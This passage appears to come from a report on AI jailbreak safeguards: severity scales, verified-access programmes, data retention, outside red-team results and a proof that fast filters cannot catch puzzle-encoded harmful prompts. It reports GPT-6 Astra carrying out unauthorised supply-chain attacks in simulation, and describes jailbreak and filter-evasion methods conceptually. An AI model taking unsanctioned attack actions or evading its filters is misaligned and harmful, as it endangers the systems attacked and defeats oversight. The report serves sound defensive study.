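The same rule largely settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If weaker public models can find everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero or close to it, and the ease of the method hardly matters. An official worried about what else the method might reach would want to score its potential, but the scale counts only what a jailbreak has been shown to add. Severity also falls whenever competitors release stronger models. If every company's model could help with a dangerous task, a jailbreak that unlocked the task on one of them would add little and score low, even though attackers as a whole would be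 better equipped than before. The scale is therefore a reasonable guide to what one company should fix first, but it doesn't measure well how much danger the public faces.

### Objections and rival scales

Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but companies and government agencies used its scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more context.

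CJS omits similar context. Its four axes don't account for where a model is deployed, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust for this themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed four axes, universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth overlap with Anthropic's. Depth covers whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment, reproducing each attack and testing it on other companies' models.

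0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third approach, which ranks jailbreak methods on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of vendors and models on which a method works carries 40% of the weight, so a method that works on many companies' models is rated more serious. Under CJS, the score can fall to zero if the same help is available elsewhere. Both choices make sense because 0DIN ranks methods and Anthropic rates the extra risk from one product, but the same jailbreak could score high on one scale and low on the other.

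Resilient Cyber also objects to companies maintaining a scale that rates failures in their own products. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its web-security guidance, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses. The article's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. The group drafting CJS includes Amazon, which reported the June bypass and has publicly clashed with Anthropic over a jailbreak. But Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells its models. The government, which disagreed most strongly about the severity, is not listed as a drafting partner, although Anthropic says it has received the government's feedback.

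## Verified-user programmes and data retention

A penetration tester and an intruder can type the same request, and the only difference between them is the tester's contract, which does not appear in the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore started verifying users as well as screening prompts. Users who prove who they are and what they work on get looser filters, and in return the provider usually keeps records of what they do.

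OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much a response can depend on the user's account. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, the service flags the chat, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner that looks for the flaw. A verified defender gets the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the defender then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, writes a tool for doing so and tries it on a test server. The prompt doesn't establish who owns the website, so the decision rests on checks OpenAI made beforehand.

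Verification helps by splitting traffic into two groups with different base rates of attack. If 100,000 requests on the invented day ask for exploits or penetration testing, and 200 come from attackers, a filter that blocks all such work stops about 500 legitimate requests for each attack. If a programme admits the users who send 80% of the legitimate requests and 1% of the attacks, nearly 80,000 legitimate requests go through along with two attacks. In the remaining traffic, the filter stops only about 100 legitimate requests for each attack. The result depends on how many honest professionals the programme reaches, and on how many attackers get in by lying or by stealing an approved account.

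### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the company should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria such as identity checks, which OpenAI wants to automate. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to a planned scale of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but did not say in the post how many had already joined.

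Verified users see fewer classifier blocks when they look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs or test patches. The safeguards still block password theft, evading detection, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber can also be used for penetration testing and red-teaming, and OpenAI first offered it to defenders of critical infrastructure. The company says it trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable. Loosening the classifier alone would not be enough for these users, because the model itself can also refuse.

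Companies apply through a form and then pass a government ID check. The terms on OpenAI's application form restrict access to the customer's own staff and forbid sharing it. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. The customer must also cover third parties' claims arising from prohibited use of its credentials, and the usual cap on its liability does not apply. As worded, this might include misuse of stolen credentials, a risk that a large bank can absorb more easily than a three-person consultancy. A separate track for governments excludes general corporate security.

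### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. In June, it let these partners move to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and promised a more systematic programme to which other organisations could apply.

The Cyber Verification Program, which also began in April, covered the less powerful Opus models and later Sonnet 5, with a single level of access. According to Anthropic, approval could unlock high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not prohibited work. An approval e-mail from September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the added access to one organisation and to the uses described in its application. Ransomware, mass data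 theft and the servers attackers use to control hijacked machines stay blocked.

In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight software |
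| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | Also evidence of the team's record, background checks and company-controlled devices | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

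In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and do not need to seek approval again for current models.

Attackers have reason to steal approved accounts, so Anthropic also checks how applicants protect theirs. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and, until 15 December 2026, allows only access keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it requires phishing-resistant login and bans these keys. These rules limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they do not protect against misuse by a dishonest employee, and Anthropic requires background checks only in the two higher tiers.

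A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single credential, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of a recent job. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. Work for clients needs a second approval, and clients may receive only finished results that staff have reviewed. Penetration-testing firms work mostly for clients, so many will need both approvals.

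### Life scientists

Biologists had fewer ways to work without the filters. In June, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry filters for a small number of researchers while leaving the cybersecurity ones on. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants and planned to admit more, but the announcement does not give the number enrolled or the tests they had to pass.

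A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. An ordinary subscription does not lift the biology filter. Approval in biology or cybersecurity does not carry over to the other field, so someone studying how attackers might tamper with DNA-synthesis machines could need both approvals.

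### Blocked after approval, or never admitted

Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about application security, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But approval doesn't end false refusals. Anthropic warns approved users that both the model and the classifiers may still block work their tier allows. Some approved users are blocked because an administrator hasn't switched the access on or because they are working in the wrong part of the company's account. Exemptions can also fail outright, as users of Opus 4.7 reported. Neither company publishes a false-refusal rate for verified users, which would be the most direct measure of whether the programmes work.

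Some people could not apply because of the product they used. On the forum of Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude, a developer of security software wrote in *Cyber blocks* that most of their prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic told them to apply through Cursor, but they found no way to do so there. The reply was that enterprise teams would get the option first. A later thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, reports that the option had become available to those teams but not to individual subscribers.

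Independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters can now join Defense Access with a paid subscription and a photo ID, but they cannot get Red Team Access because Anthropic reserves it for organisations. The same limits apply to students learning penetration testing, and those on the free plan cannot apply to either programme. Anthropic's general rules class security education as benign, but practising an attack on a training server looks much like carrying out a real one.

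An organisation's location and clients also affect its chances of approval. Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, or the risk that a government could compel access to them. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access abroad. A hospital's security team in a country that Anthropic considers risky may need the help as much as one in Ohio, but it can't fix the problem by improving its application.

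### Attacks that show up only across requests

Identity checks happen before the work begins. To find out whether an approved user, or anyone else, is misusing a model, the provider has to look at what they do over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops each variation 99% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

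1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A system that doesn't retain requests treats the successful jailbreak as ordinary traffic because it has no record of the nearly 300 blocked attempts from the same account.

This example doesn't fully justify keeping the text, since a running count of flags per account would expose the attacker just as well. The argument is stronger for campaigns in which no single request looks harmful, such as espionage divided into routine-looking tasks across several accounts, because someone has to compare the tasks themselves to see the pattern. Stored text also lets a provider check who has already used a newly discovered jailbreak, as Anthropic did when it searched its contractors' chats for biological misuse.

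From 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform. The change affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider analyses each exchange and then discards it. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data, and that its staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each access is logged, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

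The 30-day retention limit protects customers but weakens detection. If a weapons project took 90 days, no more than a third of the unflagged conversations would be available at any one time.

### The objections of business customers

Many businesses understood the reasons for the data retention rule but could not easily accept it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that companies in regulated industries handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Adding a company that stores such data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the policy had made it hard for enterprises to use the most capable models with sensitive information.

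On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. No one at Anthropic needs to read the conversations. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The Stack points out that customers still have to keep data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* identifies as Private Safety Processing.

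Giving the flags to the customer partly solves the problem of authorisation. If an alert shows someone scanning a bank's network, the bank's security staff can check whether they ordered a test, which Anthropic's reviewers could not know from the text. But the customer now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The plan is also weaker if the culprit is the customer itself, or the person who handles its alerts. Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether its systems can link the parts of an attack spread across several customers whose logs are stored separately.

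Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic argues in the same announcement that it is not enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it, so it has accepted a known gap for these customers. The risk may be small if they are mostly banks and other established companies, but the concession also suggests that Anthropic valued their business highly.

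### Who pays for fewer false refusals

Verified security professionals accept more monitoring than most users in exchange for looser filters. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cybersecurity programme, except organisations with an exemption, and human reviewers may check automated flags by default. OpenAI says its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention. The extra monitoring is reasonable from a provider's point of view, since a misused account does more damage with the filters relaxed. But security researchers often handle clients' secrets and unfixed flaws, and a provider's log of that work would be valuable to an intruder.

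The exchange is probably worth it for an established company, which already has the certificates and login systems that the programmes ask for and may soon be able to keep the logs itself. An individual has to hand over a passport and a selfie for a narrower set of permissions, and some legitimate users get none. How much they lose depends on the alternatives. The older model that answers an unverified tester may be enough for routine work but not for finding the hardest flaws. Attackers face the same restriction only if they depend on the same providers, and models outside these programmes, such as Kimi K2.7, could already find the flaws in Amazon's report.

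## Outside testing of deployed filters, and the limits of filtering

Providers publish most of the figures on how well their filters resist attack. Government institutes and independent companies check some of these figures by attacking the filters, usually with the provider's help. They can show that a filter can be broken and roughly how much work it takes, but not that it is unbreakable.

### Hours, attempts and lost ability

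Outside tests usually measure how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. If they succeed in seven hours, seven hours is enough for someone with the same skill and access. A failure is harder to interpret because its significance depends on how long the experts tried and whether they started from a method that had worked on an earlier version of the filter.

Testers also count attempts per success. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from

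(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If all 2,000 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be 0.15%, or about one in 670. A person typing prompts by hand might give up before making that many attempts, but an automated attack would not.

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model worse at the task, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. One way to calculate it is

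tax = (a − j) / (a − g)

where a is the model's normal accuracy, j its accuracy under the jailbreak, and g the accuracy of guessing. The two jailbreaks that cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% removed about 51% and 85% of its ability above guessing. Newer evidence is less reassuring. PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models* summarises a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, which found that sophisticated jailbreaks barely reduced the models' abilities.

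*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and $24 was enough in the subject where Grok was weakest. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost that high would deter most individuals, but not a criminal group or a government.

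None of these measures accounts for false refusals. Experts could never break a filter that blocked every request, so the hours or dollars mean little without the flag rate at the same threshold. When FAR.AI published its results in July 2026, Fable 5 was still sending almost all biology questions to an older model, which probably explains part of its strength in that subject.

### Why success rates on old jailbreaks mislead

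Replaying known jailbreaks and reporting how many still succeed takes much less work. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, replayed jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug-bounty company. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall considers the 11 a minimum because the June suspension cut the testing short.

The decline is progress against those particular methods. But developers train filters on variations of reported jailbreaks, so results on old jailbreaks poorly predict results on new ones. The average success rate can also be low even when one method works, and an attacker needs only one.

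Tests of Fable 5 before its launch show how misleading results against public jailbreaks can be. Anthropic reports that an unnamed partner sent the model harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and that the model complied with none of them. Red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the same safeguards with their own methods and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked for single questions.

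Research since 2025 has found that many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found the same pattern in automated attacks on the two models with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attacks adjusted the prompt over repeated attempts.

### The UK institute's record

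The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small.

The effort required to break safeguards did rise between two leading systems, released six months apart, that AISI tested on requests for help with biological misuse. One expert broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It credits such progress to extra layers of protection, including classifiers like Anthropic's, and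 to companies fixing reported jailbreaks faster. But the comparison covers only two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

UK AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

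The institute had more access than an ordinary attacker. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), AISI began testing the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. It used non-public testing tools and specially configured versions of the systems, and met OpenAI about once a week. This helped it find failures that outsiders would have trouble reproducing, probably including the jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. Hours measured under these conditions may therefore understate the time a real attacker would need, though a real attacker can keep trying after the model launches.

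AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

### Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic built realistic attack tasks to test Fable 5, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Several testers attacked Opus 4.8, protected by nearly the same filter, instead of Fable 5.

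| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on multi-step tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
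| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five on another technique | An exploit for the browser Firefox and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with a similar filter | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

The public bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds, so many were probably trying quick variations instead of developing a method. Anthropic adds that they had no API access to automate their attacks and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Its own automated attacker could go back after a block, and it completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards.

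AISI's partial success is more informative about skilled attackers. Its jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but the institute could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack and was still working on the method at launch. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. For single questions, they lasted a few hours. It is unclear whether they met the expectation for complete attacks, because the testing window was so short.

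AISI warned against comparing these times with those from its tests of other systems. It had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so the hours partly reflect how unfamiliar the setting was. They can't show whether Fable 5 was easier or harder to break than the system that took seven hours in the trends report.

Anthropic also tested its safeguards against attackers who made no effort to hide. When the task was to write exploits for the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. The filter evidently needs to accumulate evidence over a long task. 10a Labs similarly found that the classifiers recognised a broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. Accumulating evidence helps with false refusals, because the filter doesn't have to judge each step on its own, but the model may already have done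 useful work for the attacker by the time the filter fires.

### US government tests and GPT-6 Astra

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests of how well the safeguards worked and of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development.

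CAISI has also tested OpenAI's products for security flaws. One proof-of-concept attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* concludes that testers should combine ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when bugs in the software around its classifiers led to jailbreaks.

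CAISI's best-known test examined Fable 5's old and new filters during the June suspension. Anthropic reported the favourable verdict without giving the hours spent, the number of attempts or the tasks tested, so outsiders cannot compare it with AISI's findings. The company has promised to let officials test each new safeguard, which could make such tests routine.

Evidence on GPT-6 Astra's filters comes mainly from OpenAI, which says internal and external testing showed that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks is a good way to catch a patch that has stopped working, but it has the weakness described above.

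AISI's published tests of Astra measured the model with its filters off. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI disabled the cybersecurity classifiers to learn what the model would attempt without interventions, and found more unauthorised attacks than with Sol or GPT-5.5. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports on a December test that AISI had spent five months building, which simulated the network of a company with valuable research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. The test included no safeguards or human defenders.

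These results show how much harmful capability a filter now has to block. In 2025, Anthropic tolerated an occasional public jailbreak because it assumed that an attacker would need one to work for weeks or months. If a model can complete a network attack in an afternoon, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon may be enough.

### Why a faster filter cannot catch everything

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, better engineering cannot produce a perfect filter that runs significantly faster than the model it guards.

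The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard version starts with a number x and requires squaring it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. The answer is

s = x^(2^T) mod N

where N is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes p and q can take a shortcut by first dividing 2^T by (p − 1)(q − 1) and using the remainder as the exponent. For example, with N = 77 = 7 × 11, x = 2 and T = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut divides 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, no one is known to be able to recover them from N in a practical time, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

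In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that a text generator makes when it writes an ordinary-looking prompt. The guarded model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. It could block both, but the theorem covers only filters that let nearly all innocent prompts through.

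The result depends on several assumptions, and providers' systems do not satisfy all of them.

- The filter must be much faster than the model. This is true of most live filters, which is why they are affordable, but a provider reviewing logs can spend as much computing as it likes.
- The filter must have no access to the model's internals. Activation probes do, so the theorem does not directly cover them, although nothing guarantees that a probe would recognise the hidden instruction.
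- The model must be able to find and solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for this purpose and concede that its behaviour may be contrived.
- Time-lock puzzles must exist. Cryptographers generally believe that they do, but have not proved it.

Ball and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality by pointing to a 2016 theft of over $60 million in cryptocurrency, which used a type of flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed contrived. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that any current model could be attacked this way. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models that share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key the attacker can use. For such models, no filter with a realistic amount of computing could detect the harmful prompts, even if it were slower than the model. This matters mainly if someone has planted a back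 door in the model.

A filter that checks answers is harder to defeat than one that checks prompts, because a disguised prompt may still lead to a plainly dangerous answer. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their impossibility result for answers shows that even a filter that takes longer to run than the model can fail when harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. A nerve agent recipe is easy to recognise as harmful, but dual-use security work is closer to the hard cases because the same exploit can be used to test a system or to commit a crime.

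### Raising the cost and catching attackers later

The theorem shows that undetectable prompts can exist for some models, but not how long a person would need to find one for Claude or ChatGPT. It is therefore compatible with the fortyfold increase in effort that AISI measured. A filter that raises the cost of a jailbreak from $24 to $14,000 is useful even if it can never make jailbreaks impossible.

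The theorem also does not prevent a provider from catching attackers afterwards, through account reviews and saved conversations. The bounty participants were allowed to fail 100,000 times, but an attacker would have to spread that many failures over many accounts or risk a ban.

Neither measure helps once a model runs on the attacker's computer. UK AISI points out that people can remove a downloadable model's refusal training at low cost and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot patch copies it does not host. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test in which the London group Tech against Terrorism put 627 requests a terrorist might make to 134 models. All but two of the models gave useful information. The test included 13 models from which someone had stripped the safeguards, and all 13 failed.

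AISI cites estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, even a perfect filter on the closed models would delay attackers' access to a given ability by less than a year. AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can strengthen their systems and use the same abilities before attackers have easy access to them.
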